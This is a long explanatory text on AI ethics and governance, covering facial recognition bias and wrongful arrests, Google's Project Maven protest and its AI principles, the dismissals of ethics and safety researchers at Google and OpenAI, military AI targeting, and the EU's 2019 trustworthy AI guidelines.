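The companies changed their products within months, whereas courts went on using COMPAS. One reason is that the companies had an easier problem. Nobody disputed the right answer for a given portrait, and reducing errors on darker-skinned women also reduced errors overall. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that rival standards of fairness stop conflicting when prediction is nearly perfect, which software can approach when it classifies portraits but not when it predicts crime. Naming a company may work less well when fairness would require it to give something up.

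### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied a day after the results came out. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the paper misleading. He objected mainly that it tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, while police use facial recognition, which looks for the same face in other photographs. Rekognition does both, using different technology for each.

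Wood also complained that the researchers had used a version of Rekognition from before a major update in November 2018 and had not stated a confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Amazon advised police to disregard matches below 99 percent. Amazon had run the new version on 12,000 photographs of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately it classified sex. It had also compared parliamentarians' portraits with a million face images and found no false matches at the 99 percent threshold.

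Buolamwini answered that every face analysis system needs checking for bias and that even the most accurate one can be abused, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The same article quotes a sheriff's office in Washington County that neither set nor used a confidence threshold, despite Amazon's advice. About 45 AI researchers then urged Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported.

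Amazon was right that errors in classifying sex do not measure errors in identifying suspects, but its own test did not settle how reliably Rekognition identifies them. A strict threshold can eliminate false matches but also discard many true ones, and Wood did not say how many true matches Rekognition would miss at 99 percent. The result also offers little protection to people where the police apply no threshold.

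### Identifying a person

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that tests face recognition software, took up a question that Gender Shades had left open, which was whether the accuracy of face recognition also differs between demographic groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) note in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, although those studies had not tested it.

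A gender classifier takes one photograph and picks an answer from a fixed list. A recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to score how similar the faces are. If the score reaches a threshold, it reports a match. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the owner's stored face and the face of the person holding the phone. A police search is one-to-many, meaning the program compares a picture of an unknown suspect with everyone in a database. In face recognition, a false negative is a missed match, and a false positive is a match between two different people.

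Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On photographs from immigration applications, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged people.

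Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that a developer's choice of training photographs matters. Some highly accurate search algorithms were also exceptions, with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. In general, the fairest search algorithms were among the most accurate, according to Price's (2019) summary of the findings, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex*.

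A large database magnifies small differences. Let *f* be the chance that a program wrongly matches two particular strangers, and let *N* be the number of strangers in the database. If the program treats each comparison separately, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

Suppose the false match rate per comparison, *f*, is 0.00003 and the database holds 10,000 people of the same sex, age group and origin as the person in the picture. The chance of at least one false match is then 26 percent, or 95 percent for a group in which *f* is ten times as high. Police can lower both figures with a stricter threshold. Some search programs work differently, so *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's continuing test of demographic effects, recommends measuring those programs separately.

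Many investigators use no threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most similar faces, whether or not the suspect is in the database. Grother and colleagues note that the algorithm's bias then hardly affects how many false candidates appear, because every search for an absent person returns 50 of them. The outcome depends on the officer who looks through the pictures, and research cited by Grother and colleagues finds that people are often bad at this. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) links people's success at spotting false matches to the algorithm and its security settings, so their review is not an independent check on the software.

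### City bans, company pauses and the EU's limits

San Francisco banned its city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed within months. Gender Shades helped the campaign for such laws but did not start it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was already coordinating local campaigns against police surveillance, and researchers at Georgetown University had reported in 2016 that police face recognition networks covered 117 million American adults. In 2012, Brendan Klare and colleagues had found that systems of the kind American police used were less accurate on women, Black people and the young, but that finding, like Whiteacre's study of risk scores, drew little public attention. Gender Shades gave campaigners a simple result to cite. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Amazon shareholders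 who wanted the company to stop selling Rekognition to police also cited it.

Eight days after the San Francisco vote, Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. Members introduced several bills on the technology in 2019 and 2020, including one for a moratorium, but none became law.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies announced limits on face recognition within a few days of each other. IBM said it would leave the market, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it. The protests determined the timing, but two years of criticism had already made face recognition an obvious product to give up.

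These promises had limited reach. Amazon extended its pause in 2021 without an end date. In 2023, IBM signed a contract to build a biometrics platform for the British government that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 pledge because the platform would not serve mass surveillance. Police also had many other suppliers to choose from, given that the NIST test covered 99 developers.

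Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. The Act also prohibits companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It lets police search for a face in recorded footage under less strict conditions, although searches of this kind led to the known wrongful arrests in the United States.

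### Wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 because a face search had wrongly linked him to a shop theft. He had been driving home from work at the time of the crime, according to a report on TechYes, and he spent 30 hours in detention. The department later admitted to "sloppy investigative work". His case became public on 24 June 2020, about two weeks after the companies announced their pauses, so it cannot have prompted them. Williams was the first person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a face search. In 2024, according to the ACLU of Maryland, Detroit settled his lawsuit and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone.

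The list of known wrongful arrests has grown since then. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, who lost her job after her arrest, and counts at least thirteen others. Robert Dillon is the fifteenth known case, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Florida police arrested him in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a restaurant. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he had told the police he was more than 300 miles away at the time. He sued in June 2026. Most of the fifteen are Black, but Dillon is white.

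US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting, and she spent about six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that her complaint alleges the police treated a face match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no other evidence.

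The fifteen cases are only the ones that became public, a small number for a country with thousands of police departments. American police do not have to publish how often they search for faces or how often the results are wrong, so nobody can calculate an error rate. People who accept a plea deal, or never learn that a face search led the police to them, would not be counted.

Courts have begun to set a minimum standard for arrests based on face recognition. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in the city of Florence had arrested for check fraud. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The department's own policy already treated matches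 as leads that needed further evidence, and Osorio alleges that the detective ignored it. The ruling does not decide the case, but unlike a company's advice about thresholds, it allows Osorio to pursue the detective personally at this stage.

### The threshold on the British police database

British police use an algorithm from Cognitec to run about 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm and found that, at the setting police used, it returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database. The Home Office conceded that in some circumstances the algorithm was more likely to return wrong matches for certain groups.

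Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the laboratory's false positive rates at a lower threshold: 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 percent, so about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would return somebody else.

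Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 percent. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its order the following month. No one can tell from the drop alone how many of the lost matches were correct.

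The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Knowledge of the problem inside the police had led to a remedy, but without outside scrutiny it lasted about a month. By the time the public found out, the Home Office had bought a new algorithm that it said could run without significant differences between groups.

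### Whether accuracy is the remedy

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, holds that better software largely solves the problem. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) cites the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms in the NIST test. At thresholds that gave white men a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, more than half of these algorithms had rates of 0.03 percent or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. A rate of 0.03 percent is three times as high, but it is still a small risk in a single comparison. Biometric Update reported in 2026 that the top-ranked algorithms now differ very little between groups, which supports ITIF's case. On this view, a ban would stop police from using accurate software because other software is inaccurate.

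Buolamwini objects that a perfectly accurate system can still do harm. In her testimony she pointed to the Chinese authorities' use of face recognition to profile a minority, and to a report that IBM had helped New York police develop a tool to search video for people by skin tone. Higher accuracy makes both uses more effective. Fixing the bias can also require more data about the people whom surveillance already affects most. After Gender Shades, IBM assembled a more varied database of a million faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this use.

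The two sides are partly answering different questions. Better algorithms should reduce wrongful matches, and the NIST results give good reason to expect them to reduce racial differences too. But accuracy alone does not prevent wrongful arrests. The larger the database, the more likely it is to contain an innocent person who closely resembles the suspect. The complaint in the Osorio and Lipps cases is that police did not look for other evidence. A rule requiring such evidence would have protected Dillon as much as Williams, regardless of their race or the algorithm police used.

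Neither measure addresses the objection to surveillance, which becomes more pressing as the software improves. The Home Office commissioned its test of the Cognitec algorithm alongside work to "significantly increase" the number of face searches. If the new algorithm removes the measured bias, British police will lose one of the main reasons to run fewer face searches.

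## Google, 2018 to 2026: principles written after a protest, and what became of them

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google published principles for all its AI work and a list of applications it would not pursue. This promise was broader than the companies' face recognition pledges of 2020, which each covered one kind of product. Google also had money, well-known ethics researchers and a workforce willing to object, so its record since then is a test of whether a company can regulate itself under favourable conditions.

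### Project Maven and the employees' letter

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military use quickly. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the project's first task was to build software that would detect up to 38 categories of objects in the footage, including vehicles, and help analysts track people as they came and went. The military had reportedly been using the software against the Islamic State since December 2017. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* disclosed Google's part in the project in March 2018.

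Google employees had begun arguing about Maven the week before, after somebody shared information about it on an internal mailing list. Google told Conger and Cameron that it was supplying TensorFlow, its freely available machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. It said the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Google also said it was already working on policies for military uses of machine learning, so it might have published some rules even without a protest.

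Google's employees objected to what the military might do with their work on Maven, though nobody had shown that the project had hurt anyone. ProPublica and *Gender Shades*, by contrast, had measured errors in finished products. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. In an open letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, some 3,000 of them answered that the military could easily use it to help with both once Google had delivered it. They asked Google to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*.

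Gizmodo (2018) reported that by May nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition and about a dozen were resigning. More than 90 academics, including Peter Asaro, also called on Google to withdraw from Maven, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Google's one good reply was that the software was open source, so the Pentagon could keep using it even without Google's engineers.

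On 1 June 2018 Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) describes the decision as an attempt to head off a rebellion, and The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018) reports that Greene gave the backlash as the reason. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the COMPAS or Gender Shades cases offer, because the executive who announced the decision attributed it to the protest.

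### The principles of June 2018

Less than a week later Google published *AI at Google: our principles*. It set seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other six. Google called these "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and products. Many companies published similar objectives around this time. Google's document was unusual for its second list, which named four kinds of AI the company would not design or deploy:

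- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or with generally recognised principles of international law

The employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", but Google's list was narrower. Under the first item, Google could build a harmful system if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google did not specify which norms it meant in the third item. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and other matters. It is unclear whether the list would have ruled out Maven, since software that labels objects in video for an analyst is arguably not a weapon, even if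 the analyst uses it to look for people to bomb.

The principles affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so the principles may not have been decisive.

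### An external council that lasted nine days

Google alone decided what its principles meant. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight outside members were to meet four times that year. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the drone company head Dyan Gibbens, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

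More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

The employees thought that someone who opposed legal protection for transgender people should not advise on fairness. But a council that advises on technology used by billions of people has a reason to include views that are unpopular in Silicon Valley. Google chose the members before settling who the council was supposed to represent. It also gave them no power to inspect or stop a project, so even a council acceptable to everyone could only have made recommendations.

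### Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and "Stochastic Parrots"

Google's research division also had an Ethical AI team, which Timnit Gebru led with the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they wrote a paper about large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, and Google was using them in its search engine. The paper appeared as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), with Mitchell credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

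Bender and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big, and gave several reasons to think so. Training uses a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models. They cited an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

Their second argument was that training text drawn from more web pages does not necessarily represent more kinds of people. GPT-2's developers, for example, chose pages by following links from the discussion site Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filters that delete pages containing words from a list of obscenities can also delete pages where gay and transgender people write about their own lives. Once a collection of text is too big for anyone to document,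 nobody can check what a model has learned from it.

The paper's title comes from a third argument, that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning and may trust fluent text that nobody intended or checked. Bender and colleagues cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They recommended that developers spend more effort on selecting and documenting data, and consider the risks before building a model.

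In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women researchers, saying that their work on diversity made no difference. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited that email as a reason not to wait.

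Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper went to internal review a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it omitted recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He described Gebru's departure as a resignation, but she said that Google had fired her. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for confidential material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru.

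Dean's criticism of the paper had some merit. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the figure of 284 tonnes was 88 times too high, partly because the original estimate had misunderstood how the procedure worked. The claim about meaning also remains disputed, and later models solve problems that are hard to explain as stitching words together. The arguments about data don't depend on either point. But finding such faults is the job of conference reviewers, and a conference later accepted the disputed paper after peer review. A missing citation is normally a reason to revise a paper, so it does not explain why managers first demanded that this one be withdrawn.

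Dave and Dastin (2020) reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* that Google had introduced an extra review that year for papers on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, had asked researchers not to present its technology in a negative light. This supports Gebru's view that the dispute involved more than a late submission, though it does not show why Google ended her employment so abruptly.

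Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. She had used a program to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

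A similar dispute broke out at OpenAI five years later. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

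The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

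OpenAI's stated reason resembles the one Google gave for firing Mitchell more than it resembles Google's complaint about Gebru's paper. Companies have a real need to protect confidential information, but when one accuses an employee of mishandling it, the evidence is usually confidential too, so the public cannot tell a justified dismissal from a pretext. The OpenAI case adds a complication that was absent at Google, because safety researchers may have to share information with an outside evaluator for the evaluation to be useful.

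### Who pays for ethics research

Companies can dismiss their own ethics researchers, and they also fund universities, where such research might seem safer. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this funding with that of the tobacco industry, which paid for research to improve its image, influence which questions scientists asked and find sympathetic academics.

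In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) raised the same concern about the field's main conference. They pointed to medicine and public health, where researchers have long treated a company's funding of studies on its own products as a conflict of interest.

Both papers show that companies had opportunities to influence research. Showing that companies used them would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers. Medical researchers have made that comparison and found that company-funded studies favour the sponsor's product more often. The evidence about ethical AI is weaker and includes counterexamples. Gebru was working at Microsoft when she helped to expose the errors in Microsoft's face analysis software, and two leaders of a Google team helped to write "Stochastic Parrots". Influence may matter more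 in the choice of subject, but it is hard to detect there because nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to begin.

There is also a case for doing ethics work inside companies. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues including Gebru and Mitchell, argued that outside auditors usually see a system only after its release, when it may already have harmed people. An internal team can read the design documents, examine the training data and recommend against a launch. The paper acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

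Such teams have stopped some products. Dave and Dastin reported in 2021 that Google had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because Google's reviewers feared the system would repeat past discrimination by race and sex. An outside audit could not have kept that system from reaching customers, since there would have been nothing to test. But the reviewers could block products only as long as Google's management chose to listen to them. After leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with foundation money, which gave her more independence but no access to Google's unreleased systems.

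### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that the list was still online on 30 January. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave their reasons for the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and international bodies had since published common standards. They also cited global competition for AI leadership, which they believed democracies should win, and said that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

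The new principles still mention international law and human rights, and Google promised to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. The 2018 document already applied that test to harmful technologies in general, but it ruled out weapons and surveillance by category. Google now applied the test to those as well.

The argument about democracies is serious, because if hostile states build AI weapons anyway, a refusal by American companies may weaken the countries most likely to use such weapons under legal control. But it is a better reason to help democratic governments with defence than to remove the limit on surveillance, since democracies can also violate human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".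 Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) warns that Google could now sell software that selects targets or supports mass surveillance, and asks governments for binding rules.

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) makes the more general point that a company can abandon a voluntary rule whenever it likes. It was never clear how far Google had followed the old principles, but employees had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project, and the removal took that argument away.

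In April 2026 news leaked that Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks. Close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest. According to Quartz (2026), they wrote that Google could avoid contributing to harm only by rejecting all classified work, because otherwise it would have no way to know about harmful uses or stop them. They also asked for a standing ethics board that included employees.

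Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google signed anyway. The contract allows the technology to be used for "any lawful purpose". It includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful.

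The letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said employees had lost influence because layoffs had made them easier to replace and because, after 2018, Google had shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists they had used to organise. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract.

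Refusing had also become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Google had given up one contract in 2018, but by 2026 a company that kept such a promise risked losing its business with every defence contractor. In its annual report on responsible AI, Google (2026) nevertheless says that its work "continues to be guided by our AI Principles".

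### What Maven became

Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir, an American data analysis company, became the main supplier, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. This system combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, suggests possible targets and sends those that officers approve to the units that will strike them. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that about 20 soldiers using the system could match the work of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The employees had correctly predicted that the military could easily extend the project from labelling video to helping with strikes.

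The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System helped the two countries strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that, according to a US government legal brief, the military used xAI's model Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran.

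On that first day a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. By O'Connor's count it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; another report gives the number of children as 123. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, but US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved. The press has attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

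In *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) writes that the military had not updated its record of the site after the site changed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) attributes similar findings to Pentagon investigators, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. Outlook India also reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

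Palantir's denial is compatible with the reported findings. Software that correctly processes an outdated record will suggest the wrong target, and former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the software should have done. A system could warn an officer that the latest picture of a site is several years old. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that militaries do not get such features because they rarely ask for them.

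People also make errors of this kind without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Critics of Maven argue that faster targeting leaves less time to find a mistake in each record. Supporters hope that better information will spare civilians, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early military AI in Somalia, found no evidence of that. It reports that civilian harm there rose after the United States introduced AI into its targeting. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so AI may not have caused the rise.

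After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to check its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir began to emphasise protecting civilians in its marketing. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this change to the political opposition the company expects in a divided Washington. More checking could prevent another such strike if it catches old records before officers approve a target. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the new checks address what went wrong.

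## The European expert group of 2019 and other official reports

In October 2017 the heads of government of the European Union (EU) asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, for a European approach to AI. The Commission's strategy, published in April 2018, had three aims: more investment, preparation for economic and social change, and "an adequate ethical and legal framework". For the third aim, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members first met in June 2018.

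Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that reports of ethically problematic behaviour by people who build or use AI made guidance urgent. She also mentions a global "race for ethical leadership" and a worry that companies would not know which of many competing sets of principles to follow. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the group, described a commercial motive to the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021). He said Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, and the idea was that ethically trustworthy AI could set European products apart.

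The dates also suggest that scandals were only part of the reason. The Commission published its call for experts on 9 March 2018, eight days before newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited data from millions of Facebook profiles. The best-known scandals of 2018 therefore came too late to start the European process, though the COMPAS investigation, almost two years old by then, may have had some influence.

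### Who wrote the guidelines

The members came from 28 countries and included academics, trade unionists, consumer advocates and company staff. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With three more from industry associations, business had half the seats. Only four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP in effect had three seats, while no academic specialist in data protection had any. Smuha defends including companies on the grounds that they would be the ones applying the guidelines, which were voluntary.

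The group met nine times in nine months. It had to adopt its text by consensus if possible, and any member could write a dissenting opinion instead of signing, but none of them, including Metzinger, did.

The European expert group published draft guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Some commenters objected that the draft blurred law and ethics, so companies might treat good intentions as a substitute for legal duties. The final version, published on 8 April 2019, therefore makes lawfulness, ethics and robustness separate requirements for trustworthy AI.

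### Four principles, seven requirements and a checklist

The expert group drew its principles from earlier documents. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel that advises the Commission, had proposed nine principles in 2018, and its representative presented them at the expert group's first meeting. For its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI used five principles from AI4People, a project that had compared six earlier sets of principles, including those nine. Four of the five (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be just) came from medical ethics. AI4People had added "explicability", which means that people can understand how a system reaches its results and find out who is responsible for it.

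Whether to include a duty to do good was one of the group's most disputed questions. The final version leaves it out and has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these the group derived seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make their own informed decisions and supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and reliable, resists attacks and has a fallback plan.
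- Privacy and data governance: its operators protect personal data, check the data's quality and control access.
- Transparency: others can trace and explain its decisions, and people know that they are dealing with AI.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias, disabled people can use it, and its developers consult those it affects.
- Societal and environmental wellbeing: its developers consider its effects on society, democracy and the environment.
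- Accountability: auditors can examine it, its operators report harm, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

A checklist turns each requirement into questions for developers and users of AI. One is whether they have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights. The group had hoped to try the list on a few real uses before releasing it, but ran out of time, so the Commission invited organisations to test it until December 2019. The group published a revised version in July 2020. The checklist is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for answering the questions badly or not at all.

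### Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and systems that hide the fact that they are AI. Klöver and Fanta report that industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the entire document. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, made sure the term was deleted. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

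Metzinger called the result ethics washing. He told university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. The mathematician Olle Häggström had helped him write passages that the group did not use. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed with the charge. Yet in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of but still the best document of their kind in the world, and wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

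The two published versions confirm some of the softening. The draft of December 2018 already discussed the proposed red lines as "critical concerns", and the group admitted that it could not agree on how serious they were. But elsewhere the draft stated that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The final version omits that sentence and accepts scoring if there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair. The two texts do not show who asked for the change.

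The final version of the document treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so Metzinger went too far when he said that it contained no non-negotiable principles. It also states that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger (2019) acknowledged, in slides for a panel at the European Parliament, that such situations can arise. The clause is weak because the group did not name any use that fails the test, so a company that wants to sell a face recognition system decides for itself whether the trade-off is acceptable.

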